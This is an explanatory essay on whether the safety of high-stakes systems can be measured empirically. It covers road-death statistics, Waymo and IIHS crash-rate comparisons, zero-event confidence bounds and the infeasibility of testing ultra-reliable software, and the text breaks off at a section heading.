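# Can safety be measured empirically in high-stakes systems?

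## What safety and measurement mean for high-stakes systems

Safety engineering is the work of keeping machines and organisations from killing people or causing other serious losses. One early problem was the boilers of high-pressure steam engines, which exploded frequently in the first half of the nineteenth century because engineers understood the engine much better than the boiler, as Nancy Leveson of MIT recounts in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The field now covers aircraft, nuclear reactors, medical equipment, driverless cars and, more recently, advanced AI models. Regulators and the public want to know how safe these systems are, and many of them would like a number, but experts disagree about whether observation can provide one.

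Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an event that brings an unplanned and unacceptable loss. An absence can't be measured directly, as pressure can, so people infer safety from harm by counting accidents or pointing out that there were none. In *Safety-III* (2026), Leveson warns against reading much into a clean record. She argues that when no losses occur, people often believe that risk has fallen, although only their perception of it has changed. Overconfidence may then lead them to behave in ways that raise the risk. She is right that a year without accidents does not make a plant safer, but it is some evidence of how safe the plant already was. The strength of that evidence depends on how heavily the plant was used that year.

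### Harm, hazard, risk and exposure

Harm means death, injury or any other loss that the people concerned find unacceptable. A hazard is a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm, whether or not it has done so yet. For example, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025) reports 264 occasions in fiscal year 2024 when the warning signal at a railway crossing failed to start at least 20 seconds before the train arrived. Each of these failures was a hazard, although most presumably harmed no one.

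Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. A failed signal at a railway crossing poses much more risk on a school bus route than on a farm track used by one tractor a week. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers apply all their safety measures. At a crossing with working lights and barriers, it includes the risk that a driver will steer around the barrier.

Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts the harm, such as miles, flight hours or reactor-years. Leaving it out can hide a large change. In the second quarter of 2020, during the pandemic, 9,164 people died on American roads, almost the same number as a year earlier. But people drove about a quarter fewer miles, so the death rate rose from 1.09 to 1.43 per 100 million miles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities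 And Fatality Rate* (2026).

### Reliability is a different property

Reliability is the probability that a system meets its specification for a stated time under stated conditions. Leveson rejects the belief that reliable systems are safe, which she calls one of the most pervasive assumptions in engineering. Reliability is a tempting substitute for safety because engineers can often estimate it by running the system and recording its failures.

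Her example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing toxic material that harms its neighbours. An accident can also happen when every part of a machine works reliably. When the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software, following its specification, treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have prevented this, because both had worked as specified and the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

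A system can also be unreliable and safe. Engineers call a design fail-safe if it breaks down into a harmless state. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks may be very unreliable and will delay many trains, but the delays injure nobody.

Sometimes an engineer has to give up some safety to get more reliability, or the reverse. A stronger pressure tank fails less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage is greater. In a nuclear weapon, the best protections against accidental detonation also make it less likely to detonate on command.

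In her 2026 paper, Leveson writes that safety depends on context while reliability does not. Her example is a gun, which is equally reliable whether it is fired in an empty desert or a crowded mall. This is true of the gun because its mechanism works under much the same conditions in both places, but the reliability of software does depend on context. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) points out that a program fails only when it meets an input that triggers one of its faults, so the same program may be very reliable for one user and much less so for another. Leveson's own earlier definition is consistent with this, since it includes the phrase "given conditions". Safety and reliability are therefore both properties of a system in a particular use, and a figure obtained in one setting does not automatically apply in another.

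### What a measurement requires

An empirical measurement needs an operational definition (a rule for what to count), a unit, a procedure that others can repeat, a stated uncertainty, and some reason to think that the number reflects what it is meant to measure. Counts of road deaths meet these requirements about as well as any safety statistic, but meeting each one still takes some work.

The number of road deaths depends on how a road death is defined. NHTSA counts a death if it follows within 30 days of a crash that involved a motor vehicle on a road open to the public. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit organisation, counts deaths within a year and includes those in driveways, parking lots and private roads. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives 16,750 deaths, or 1.02 per 100 million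 miles. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give 18,460 deaths, or 1.12 per 100 million miles, for the same months. The difference of about a tenth comes from the definitions, not from a mistake by either body.

The difference in definitions does not quite explain the whole gap, though. The National Safety Council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates* reports that NHTSA's rule leaves out 800 to 1,000 late deaths and 900 to 1,900 deaths off the public roads each year. Half of that total is at most 1,450, but the two counts for the half-year differ by 1,710. If the omitted deaths fall fairly evenly over the year, a few hundred deaths remain unexplained, probably because of estimation errors or differences in the underlying records.

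Outsiders can only partly repeat the procedure. NHTSA keeps a census of fatal crashes, but the census takes a long time to complete, so the agency produces early figures with a statistical model that relates the census to faster reports from the states, region by region and month by month. NHTSA has published the method, so outsiders can criticise the early estimates, but they cannot rerun them because the faster reports are not public.

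The council checks its early estimates of road deaths against later death certificates. The estimates were off by 3.1 per cent for the first half of 2024 and 0.7 per cent for the first half of 2025. That is impressive accuracy, but the council reports a fall in deaths of only 2 per cent for the first half of 2026, and an error as large as the one in 2024 could account for all of it.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because even a real fall in the death rate does not show that driving became safer. NHTSA has been supporting programmes that let ambulance crews give blood transfusions before patients reach hospital, and it cites research in which this cut deaths among severely bleeding patients by 37 per cent. Such programmes lower the death rate without preventing crashes. The rate is enough to track how many people die on the roads, but assessing how well people or computers drive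 requires separating the effects of driving from those of medicine, vehicle design, weather and traffic, which cannot be done from the rate alone.

When accidents are very rare, there may be hardly any harm to count, so people measure hazards instead. For airports, the Department of Transportation keeps a weighted index of runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person on the runway creates a danger of collision. It aims to keep the index at or below 0.38 per million operations for commercial aviation. The index gives the department far more events to learn from than collisions would, but using it to measure safety requires assuming that fewer close calls mean fewer collisions and that the weights reflect how dangerous each kind of close call is.

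### Safer than before, safer than the alternative, safe enough

Even people with good data tend to confuse whether a system is safer than it was, whether it is safer than the alternative, and whether it is safe enough. NHTSA's figures are relevant to the first question, since they show that the American death rate fell from 1.05 to 1.02 in a year. They do not show whether the same people would have been safer on a train, or whether the benefits of driving justify 16,750 deaths in six months.

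In a post on the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) page, Simon Burton, then director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, classified regulators' answers to that question for driverless cars. A report for the German transport ministry recommended that automated driving systems should, on average, avoid hazardous situations better than a human driver does. A French principle requires any new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces. Both rules compare the system with an alternative, so both need a benchmark rate of harm. Burton notes that one could dispute the benchmark by arguing that an automated car is a new kind of technology, not a replacement for a driver. The benchmark also depends on which drivers are counted, since the average includes drunk and exhausted ones.

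A third rule, common in the regulation of dangerous industries, requires the operator to bring risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost out of proportion to its benefit. Under this rule, a self-driving car might be safer than the average driver and still not be safe enough, if its maker had skipped an affordable improvement. Burton imagines a system that is unusually bad at recognising road workers. Most of the motorway has no road workers, so the flaw would barely affect the car's average safety, and the car might well be safer overall than human drivers. He doubts that a court or the public would tolerate such a system, and he is probably right.

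Researchers can, at least in principle, test empirically whether a system is safer than it was or safer than an alternative. Whether it is safe enough also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Littlewood similarly argues that society, usually through its regulators, determines the acceptable risk, and that engineers must reach that level and demonstrate that they have.

The phrase "How safe is safe enough?" goes back to the 1969 work of Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, who thought the question had an empirical answer. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* proposed a way to measure the benefits of technologies in public use against the accidental deaths they cause. Starr argued that society had reached acceptable balances between the two "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps", so researchers could find those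 balances in the historical record. He estimated that about four deaths a year were connected with conventional electricity for every million-kilowatt power station, and used this figure as a yardstick for nuclear power.

A major strength of the approach is that it uses data on what people did rather than what they say in surveys. But a record of past deaths shows only what risks people lived with, and they may not have agreed to those risks or even known about them. Trial and error also works only if society can withstand the errors. Leveson similarly argues that as a single accident in a modern system becomes more damaging, learning from accidents is no longer enough, and engineers have to put more effort into preventing the first one. A standard based on coal-fired power stations, which kill a few people at a time, may be a poor guide to a technology that could kill many at once.

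### Typical targets

Several industries have nevertheless written down a number.

| System | Event | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American roads | Death within 30 days of a crash | 1.18 or fewer per 100 million vehicle miles in 2026 | U.S. Department of Transportation |
| American airlines | Death from flight operations | 4.4 or fewer per million people on board | U.S. Department of Transportation |
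| Flight control in civil aircraft | Failure of the control system | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Littlewood |
| Protection software at Sizewell B, a British reactor | Failure to act when needed | 1 in 1,000 demands | Littlewood |

Ranking these systems by their targets would be a mistake because the targets measure different things. The road figure is about twelve times the one for flight control, but it counts deaths per mile, while the aviation figure counts failures per hour. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3.5 deaths per ten million hours of driving. The aviation figure of one in a billion also covers only one way in which an aircraft can fail.

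The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the one-in-a-billion target was derived. The calculation starts from the accident record and attributes a tenth of accidents to aircraft systems, or four per ten million flight hours. To improve on that record, the objective was set at less than one per ten million hours. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so dividing the objective among them gives one in a billion for each. The target therefore depends partly on an observed accident rate, but also on a rough estimate of the share due to aircraft systems, a decision about how much improvement to require, and a convenient round number of failure conditions. The road target, by contrast, is a step in a downward trend, and the country had already beaten it in 2025, when NHTSA put the rate at 1.10.

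The Sizewell figure uses another unit, failures per demand, because protection software sits idle until something goes wrong. One failure in 1,000 demands means one failure in 1,000 years if the reactor needs the software once a year, or one in 100 years if it needs it ten times a year. For a whole reactor, engineers commonly use core damage per reactor-year, the chance of serious fuel damage during one year of operating one reactor. They calculate most of that figure from the estimated failure rates of parts and the ways failures can combine, a method called probabilistic risk assessment.

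There are four positions on whether anyone can show that a system meets targets like these. Some researchers and companies hold that safety can be measured by counting harm over a known exposure and comparing the rate with a benchmark, usually the rate for human operators. Software reliability specialists object that the most dangerous systems require a failure rate too low for any feasible amount of testing to confirm before use. Many safety engineers want a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with test results, operating records and the design as evidence. Others deny that safety is a single quantity, because it depends on who bears the harm, what kind of harm it is, and what the system is for.

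## The view that safety can be measured by counting harm

People want safe machines because they do not want to be hurt or killed, and researchers can count injuries and deaths. Counting requires no theory of how a machine works. A count includes harm from causes nobody foresaw, such as the interaction that destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, as well as harm from causes engineers had listed. As exposure grows, the number of harmful events per unit of exposure approaches a steady rate, and statisticians can calculate how far the observed rate is likely to be from the true one.

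Driverless taxis are the best test of this view so far. They share the streets with millions of human drivers, whose crashes the police have recorded for decades, and they have now driven far enough to have had many crashes too. Most of the American evidence concerns Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

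### From crashes to a rate

Measuring safety by counting harm requires choosing which outcome to count. Scrapes are common enough to give a precise rate quickly, but few people worry about them, and the deaths people fear most are rare. Some outcomes also mean different things for automated and human drivers. A tow usually indicates a bad crash, but Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which only the other party's vehicle was. Companies tow an automated vehicle whenever it cannot resume driving itself, even if the crash has only knocked a sensor out of place. Damage cannot explain the difference, because the automated vehicle is usually standing still when the other vehicle hits it. Airbag deployment is a fairer outcome, since airbags inflate in much the same kind of impact whoever is driving.

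Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report the crashes of their automated vehicles, but researchers still need a rule for which crashes to count. Waymo counts only those in which something touched its car, because police databases also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. The same rule therefore applies to Waymos and human drivers, but it misses some harm. For example, it excludes a crash in October 2025 because nothing touched the Waymo involved. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), the Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, could not continue and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

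A crash count also has to be divided by miles driven to give a rate, and no national rule requires companies to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, while its competitors publish little or none. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its crash reports are public, but nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate without the mileage. A company with a poor record has a reason to keep its mileage private, so it would be a mistake to assume that Waymo's results apply to the others.

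A fleet's crash rate has to be compared with a benchmark that covers the same kinds of road, in the same places and years, and uses the same unit. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, while drivers covered 3.2 trillion miles, which makes 1.9 crashes per million miles. Since most crashes involve more than one vehicle, 10.5 million vehicles crashed, or 3.3 per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make an average fleet look more than 70 per cent worse than average.

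Crash rates also depend heavily on location and are higher in dense districts than in quiet ones. Waymo therefore divides each city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its cars drive there. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages.

Unequal reporting also distorts comparisons between human drivers and self-driving cars. Federal researchers estimate that American drivers fail to report more than half of all crashes to the police, including about a third of those that cause injury. Self-driving car companies have to report far smaller incidents, and their cars carry sensors that record every bump. An analyst can correct for this by adding unreported crashes to the human count, or by counting only the company crashes that a human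 driver would have reported.

The last step is to calculate an interval that accounts for chance. A fleet that had 64 crashes might have had 55 or 75 with the same driving. If crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. If 100 crashes are expected, the standard deviation is 10, or 10 per cent. If 10,000 are expected, it is 100, or 1 per cent. City benchmarks are based on tens or hundreds of thousands of human crashes, so nearly all the chance error comes from the driverless fleet.

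### What a record of zero can prove

The square root is no help when a fleet has had no events at all, but such a record still limits how high the rate can be. Suppose that the true rate is r events per mile and the fleet drives m miles. If we cut the distance into n short stretches, each has a chance of about rm/n of containing an event, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rm/n)^n. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches

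P(no events) = e^(−rm).

The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate r that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of zero events over the exposure m. Setting e^(−rm) = 0.05 gives rm = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so the limit is about 3/m. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had at least one event more than 95 per cent of the time.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human driving then led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have taken twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

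Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the required 275 million. Covering that distance without a death is harder. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have a 5 per cent chance of having none. Even a fleet twice as safe would have only about a 22 per cent chance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Stricter targets also raise the distance. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives a worked example in which showing half the human rate with a safety factor of two takes 844 million failure-free miles.

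Crashes in general are hundreds of times more frequent than fatal ones, so researchers can measure their rate over a much shorter distance.

### The Insurance Institute's study

The most careful study from outside the industry comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 federal records of crashes by automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies often filed updates and because General Motors and Cruise, for example, both had to report each Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.

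The researchers then read the companies' written descriptions. They excluded 88 incidents that happened off the public road, 76 that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car, and 107 in which a person had been driving. Some incidents fell into more than one group, so the exclusions came to 239. Two more descriptions were too incomplete to use, which left 736 crashes.

For each of the 736 crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always answered "yes" if an airbag had inflated, but usually not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the cases where they did not. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and they counted both, which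 makes the driverless cars look less safe. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and in 64 of those no human driver was in the car.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles in the same period. Human drivers had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. The driverless rate was 68 per cent lower. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes.

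A 95 per cent interval around the 64 crashes shows how much of this could be luck. A fleet would have 64 or more crashes only 2.5 per cent of the time if the expected number were 49.3, and 64 or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time if it were 81.7. The interval therefore runs from about 49 to 82 crashes, or from 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. Even the upper end, 82, is too far below 203 for chance alone to explain the gap.

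The results vary more by city. The expected number in this table is the human rate in each city multiplied by Waymo's mileage there.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo per million miles | Humans per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
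| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 203 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, which IIHS's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives as 4 per cent because of rounding. The Austin result is almost uninformative because two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, or from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

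Adding up the expected crashes for each city gives 192, while the overall human rate gives 203. The two differ because the overall rate gives most weight to the places where humans drive most, whereas Waymo drove a third of its miles in San Francisco. Using 192 lowers the overall reduction only from 68 to 67 per cent, so the mix of cities explains little of the reduction.

The Poisson interval allows only for chance. Judgement about which crashes to count could change the result much more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample of 736, and the researchers set aside 308 of them as too minor. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate, while counting only the 25 they marked as a definite "yes" would give 0.5. But Waymo would only be as bad as human drivers if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of those 308 crashes, which seems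 very unlikely.

Two checks on their judgement suggest a smaller error. Teoh and colleagues found signs of police involvement in 16 per cent of the crashes they had marked "no", 42 per cent of the "maybes" and 68 per cent of the "yeses". Together, these percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted, although they conclude that their count is, if anything, too high. Some of those officers may have come because a robotaxi was blocking the street. Jang used a language model to apply a written rubric to the same kind of descriptions and judged 26.8 per cent of crashes reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6 per cent. If Waymo's count of reportable driverless crashes rose in proportion, it would be about 79, and the rate would still be 61 per cent below the human one.

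A deeper problem is that the companies write the descriptions. Jang compared them with other fields in the same federal reports and found that 18 per cent of the descriptions of crashes with an inflated airbag did not mention it. The wording also seems to matter. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the language model's reading of the description matched in only 7. This casts some doubt on findings about who hit whom that rely on the descriptions. Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than people did, based on two such crashes. This result probably holds, because Jang's analysis of rear-end crashes used the contact data instead and also found that automated vehicles rarely hit the other vehicle.

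Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the other weaknesses. They compared Waymo's cars in San Francisco with drivers across a much wider region that includes Oakland, and they could not adjust for the time of day or the type of vehicle. The official estimate of human mileage in Phoenix fell by almost a fifth in 2024 while the number of crashes barely changed. This raised the human crash rate and may reflect an error in the records. The injury figures are also biased because driverless cars often travel empty. Nearly half of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo with nobody inside. The injury rate was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers, partly because fewer people were there to be hurt. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash causes injury.

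None of this comes close to eliminating the gap in crash rates. David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". Both the conclusion and its qualification are fair. The study covers one company, four cities and no freeways, and it cautions that beating the human average does not by itself make a car safe. It also expresses doubt that anyone can keep reading every description by hand as fleets grow, and calls for NHTSA to require mileage reports and publish one clean record per crash.

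### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers that covers more than five times the mileage in the institute's study. The latest version includes data through June 2026 and adds Atlanta to the four cities above. It gives percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, so readers can calculate the expected and observed numbers of crashes.

| Outcome in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Observed | Reduction |
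|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The interval for three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Even with 8.8 events, Waymo would have had only about 15 per cent of the serious crashes expected from human drivers. The objection about empty cars applies less to the airbag figures, since Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

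Waymo called the data "unequivocal" in its September 2026 announcement and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the difference between the first two figures in the table's top row. Nobody can identify those people, and the estimate is only as accurate as the benchmark of 1,024.

Waymo's benchmark is much higher than the institute's. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in the areas where it operates at 3.77 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. In San Francisco the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises its benchmark by nearly half. Most of the remaining difference in San Francisco probably arises because Waymo gives the most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most.

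The San Francisco benchmark supplies more than half of the injury crashes in Waymo's expected total. In the other four cities, Waymo's rates imply about 470 expected injury crashes, against 127 observed, a reduction of 73 per cent. Those cities had one serious-injury crash, against about 25 expected. Keeping San Francisco but dropping the correction for unreported crashes gives a reduction in injury crashes of about 74 per cent. A sceptic could reasonably replace Waymo's 82 per cent with a figure in the seventies, but a much lower figure seems hard to justify.

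The pattern across crash types also suggests that the driving itself is better. At intersections, where a careful driver can avoid many crashes, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In rear-end crashes, which the car in front can do much less to avoid, the numbers were 88 and 169. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved an injury or an inflated airbag, and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. However, the review relied on Waymo's own descriptions, which have the weaknesses that Jang found.

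Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on the police or on crash descriptions. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which people make against the party they hold responsible. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Over about 25 million miles, it had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. The better safety equipment in new cars might explain some of the difference, so the researchers also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent.

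These studies count a different kind of event and reach much the same result, which is reassuring. But Waymo took part in them, and they cover less than a tenth of its current mileage. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American association of insurers, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of losses before its members price automated miles differently.

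### Why the evidence on deaths is weaker

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the automated vehicles in their records. For Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, this is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers on the same kinds of road had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national death rate because it counts each vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which are safer per mile.) At that rate, about 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected in 50 million miles, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about a third of the time. The rule of 3, which divides 3 by the miles driven, gives an upper limit of 6 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

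Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number rises to about 6. This figure is rough because it applies the institute's rate for 2021 to 2024 to a later period and a different mix of cities. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes for comparison, but at least two are on record. *Waymo Crash Data*, a web page by the law firm DAM Firm, lists one in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. The other happened in Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025. A motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the taxi left the road for a parking lot, and a second car then struck the rider or the motorcycle, according to two accounts from Understanding AI, the earlier of which is *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*.

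Waymo's category of serious injury or death contains three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The true number is two or three, unless Waymo failed to obtain the police report for some other fatal crash. That is at most half of the expected six, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time and three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time.

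The upper limit leads to the same conclusion. For zero events it was 3 divided by the exposure, and the 3 becomes 6.3 for two events and 7.8 for three. Over 271.3 million miles, that gives upper limits of 2.3 and 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, both above the human rate of 2.2. Waymo may well be much less deadly than human drivers, but the count of deaths cannot yet rule out that it is slightly more deadly. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. If no further fatal crash occurred, the upper limit for two crashes would fall below the human rate at about 286 million miles, which Waymo would have reached within about a month at its pace of four million miles a week.

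The few cases available do not support the assumption that deaths have fallen by 95 per cent, as serious injuries have. Among human drivers, roughly one in ten crashes in Waymo's most serious category is fatal. If both known deaths are in that category, the proportion for Waymo is at least two in three. These numbers are tiny, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. A cautious car can avoid most of the crashes it would otherwise cause, but it can do little when someone else hits it at high speed.

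Waymo has also tried to estimate its software's effect on deaths by simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but errors in the simulation affect the results. The simulation also covers only crashes that humans have had, so it cannot reveal new ways the software might cause a death.

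The method's weakest assumption is that crashes are independent. This is reasonable for human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, but the cars in a driverless fleet run much the same software and may depend on the same network. In early April 2026, the robotaxis of Apollo Go, a Chinese service, stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had by then driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. A failure of this kind could add more deaths in an hour than a fleet had recorded in all its previous miles, and a Poisson interval calculated from those miles would not have accounted for that risk.

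## The view that the safety required lies beyond any feasible test

Waymo gathered its crash record while carrying passengers, but for a new airliner or reactor, where a single failure might kill hundreds of people, regulators want the evidence before the system enters service. Many researchers deny that any test can supply it. They have two arguments, which people often conflate. The statistical argument is that the target failure rate is so low that a test would take centuries. The argument about knowledge is that engineers choose test conditions according to what they believe matters, and if they are wrong, even an endless test may miss the problem.

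### Ten billion hours

The classic statement of the statistical argument is by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software may seem an odd subject for statistics, because it does not wear out as metal does. But nobody can say when the next input that triggers a fault will arrive, so the failures come at random times. If every input is equally likely to cause a failure, the formula used for crashes applies here too. With a mean time to failure of μ hours, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

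P(failure) = 1 − e^(−t/μ).

Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. If μ is the mean time to failure in hours, the limit is reached when 1 − e^(−10/μ) = 10^(−9). For such a small probability the left side is almost exactly 10/μ, so μ is about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Testing many copies at once divides the average wait for a failure by the number of copies, but 10 copies would still need about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would need 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

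Even 114 years is too short, because it is only the average wait for one failure. By the rule of 3, 10,000 copies would have to run for 342 years without any failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the target. The example is ten times stricter, though, than the usual aviation target of one in a billion per flight hour. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the failure-free hours that several targets require. The table applies the same rule to a wider range of targets and adds the length of the test.

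| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | With 10 copies | With 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 billion hours | 30 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Testing can confirm modest targets. For systems that act only on demand, Littlewood calculates that 4,600 demands without a failure give 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, and 46,000 demands give the same confidence in a rate of at most one in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the Sizewell B reactor's protection software.

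Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose a tester begins with no opinion about the failure rate r and treats all values as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of r is t₀e^(−rt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−rt), over that density gives

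P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a year without failing thus has only an even chance of lasting another year. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be one in a billion, the failure-free run t₀ has to be about ten billion hours, the same figure as before. A tester with good prior reasons to trust the system could accept a shorter run, but would have to defend those reasons.

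### Extrapolating from repaired bugs

Most programs reach their final version through months of testing and repair, and ignoring that history seems wasteful. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failure rates of successive versions and extrapolate it to the final version, so that version doesn't need a long test of its own.

Butler and Finelli tried this on A1, one of six programs from an earlier experiment. With one bug removed, A1 failed on 98 per cent of inputs, and with six removed it failed on 0.08 per cent. On the fitted curve, each further repair divides the failure rate by about four. At ten inputs a second, a 10-hour flight has 360,000 inputs, so a target failure probability of one in a billion per flight works out to about 2.8 × 10^(−15) per input. According to the curve, A1 would reach that level after 23 repairs.

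But testers can repair only the bugs they have seen. On the same curve, the 23rd bug would cause a failure about once in 10^14 inputs, and at normal running speed would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The waits are so long for every program because the last bug that must be fixed causes failures only slightly more often than the target allows. A program that improves quickly needs fewer repairs, but its last bug still causes failures extremely rarely. The program with the 45,000-year wait needed only nine repairs. The calculation also favors the models by assuming that a curve fitted to six points still holds at failure rates hundreds of billions of times lower.

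Littlewood adds evidence from real projects. When the 40th failure occurred in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure at that point. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times, so each gain in reliability took more testing than the last. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years.

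A repair may also introduce a new fault, and nothing in the program's history limits how bad that fault could be. Littlewood's cautious answer is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free hours since the last repair, but this gives up the advantage that the growth models were supposed to provide.

### Several programs instead of one

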